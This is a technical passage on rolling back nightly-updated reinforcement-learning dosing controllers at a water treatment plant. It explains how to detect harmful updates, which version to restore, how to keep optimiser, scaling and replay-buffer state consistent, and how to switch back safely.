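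Forecasting what the incumbent would have earned is the cheapest method because it needs no switching, but it is also the most prone to error. If the forecast doesn't include the strength of the coagulant, a weak delivery will look like a harmful update. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) identifies other changes made at the same time as a source of bias in switchback experiments too. Engineers can avoid some of these errors by never releasing an update on a day when chemicals are delivered or a filter is replaced.

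Another option is to run the frozen incumbent on, say, one day in ten and keep those days out of the training data. If the incumbent's reward has fallen along with the fine-tuned controller's, the plant has probably changed. *DARLING* (2026) describes a learning program that similarly uses regular probing episodes only to detect change.

Engineers can roll back an update before they are sure it caused the problem. If a harmful update loses 10 points a day and a good one gains 2, rolling back is worthwhile whenever the chance that the update is harmful exceeds one in six, provided the old policy still suits the plant.

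### Choosing what to restore

The previous version is often the wrong one to restore. If the controller is updated nightly and the alarm takes 10 days to sound, the last ten versions may all be harmful. The last day on which the CUSUM chart's sum was zero gives a rough starting date for the decline. Larsen and colleagues found that their own method, which compares possible starting dates within a moving window, identified the right date more often than CUSUM. Either estimate can be off by days, so engineers should choose a version from well before the estimated date, preferably one with a long record of good service.

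If learning is to resume after a rollback, the value function and optimiser state have to come from the same version as the policy's parameters. A newer value function will soon push the policy back towards the harmful doses. The optimiser state holds running averages of past updates, which many training programs use to choose the next one. If the program keeps the recent averages, its first new updates will continue in the same direction as before the rollback.

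Input scaling is easy to overlook in a rollback, and a mismatch can do immediate harm. Suppose the old policy received river turbidity minus 5, divided by 3, so a storm reading of 20 NTU gave an input of 5. A program has since updated the scaling to subtract 8 and divide by 6. The same reading now gives an input of 2, which the old policy learned to treat as 11 NTU. If the policy doses 25 mg/L plus 1 mg/L for each NTU, it will choose 36 mg/L instead of 45 mg/L.

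Deciding what to keep in the replay buffer takes more judgement. Engineers should remove readings from a broken sensor, because the restored policy would learn the same mistake from them. They should keep accurate records of harmful doses, since these show what those doses do. If the investigation finds that the plant itself changed, they should not restore the whole old buffer, because such a change makes earlier experience less reliable (*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

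### Switching back without a jolt

The restored policy should run in the background for at least the dead time before it takes over, so that its inputs include the doses the plant actually received. If it uses accumulated error or a memory of recent measurements, engineers have to set these to suit current conditions. The limiter should measure each change from the current dose, as after an override. The faster upward limit would then bring a dose of 24 mg/L back to 30 mg/L in 15 minutes. A hard trigger leaves no time for a warm-up, so a simple conventional controller is a better choice in that case than an old neural network.

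Engineers also need to block the rejected update from returning. With the same data, the learning program will probably produce a similar candidate the next night, and the plant could alternate between good and bad policies for weeks. The block should last until someone has found the cause and added the failure to the release tests. If no one can find the cause, the next candidate should at least be trained with substantial new data. Two rollbacks within a month would be a good reason to pause all learning until engineers have reviewed the program.

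### What a rollback can't restore

A rollback restores a policy that suited the plant as it used to be. Suppose nightly learning has raised the dose from 30 to 35.3 mg/L to make up for the weak coagulant in the earlier example. If an unrelated fault then triggers a rollback, the old policy returns the dose to 30 mg/L. That is 5.3 mg/L too low and could raise turbidity from 0.16 to about 0.27 NTU, which is close to the limit and worse than the effect of many bad updates.

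Software can guard against this by comparing the two policies' doses on current readings before it switches. If the doses differ by more than, say, 3 mg/L, an operator should choose the dose unless the hard trigger has already fired. Engineers should also run this comparison every week, even when nothing is wrong, to know which stored versions are still usable.

A rollback also cannot remove what a bad policy has already put into the process. The last half hour of doses is still on its way to the filter, and cloudy water may already have left the plant. A filter fouled by weeks of excess coagulant stays fouled until someone cleans it. In the earlier example of a bad trial, the incumbent scored only 90 points a day for the first ten days after the rollback. Engineers who expected an immediate recovery could blame the river for those low scores and release the same update again.
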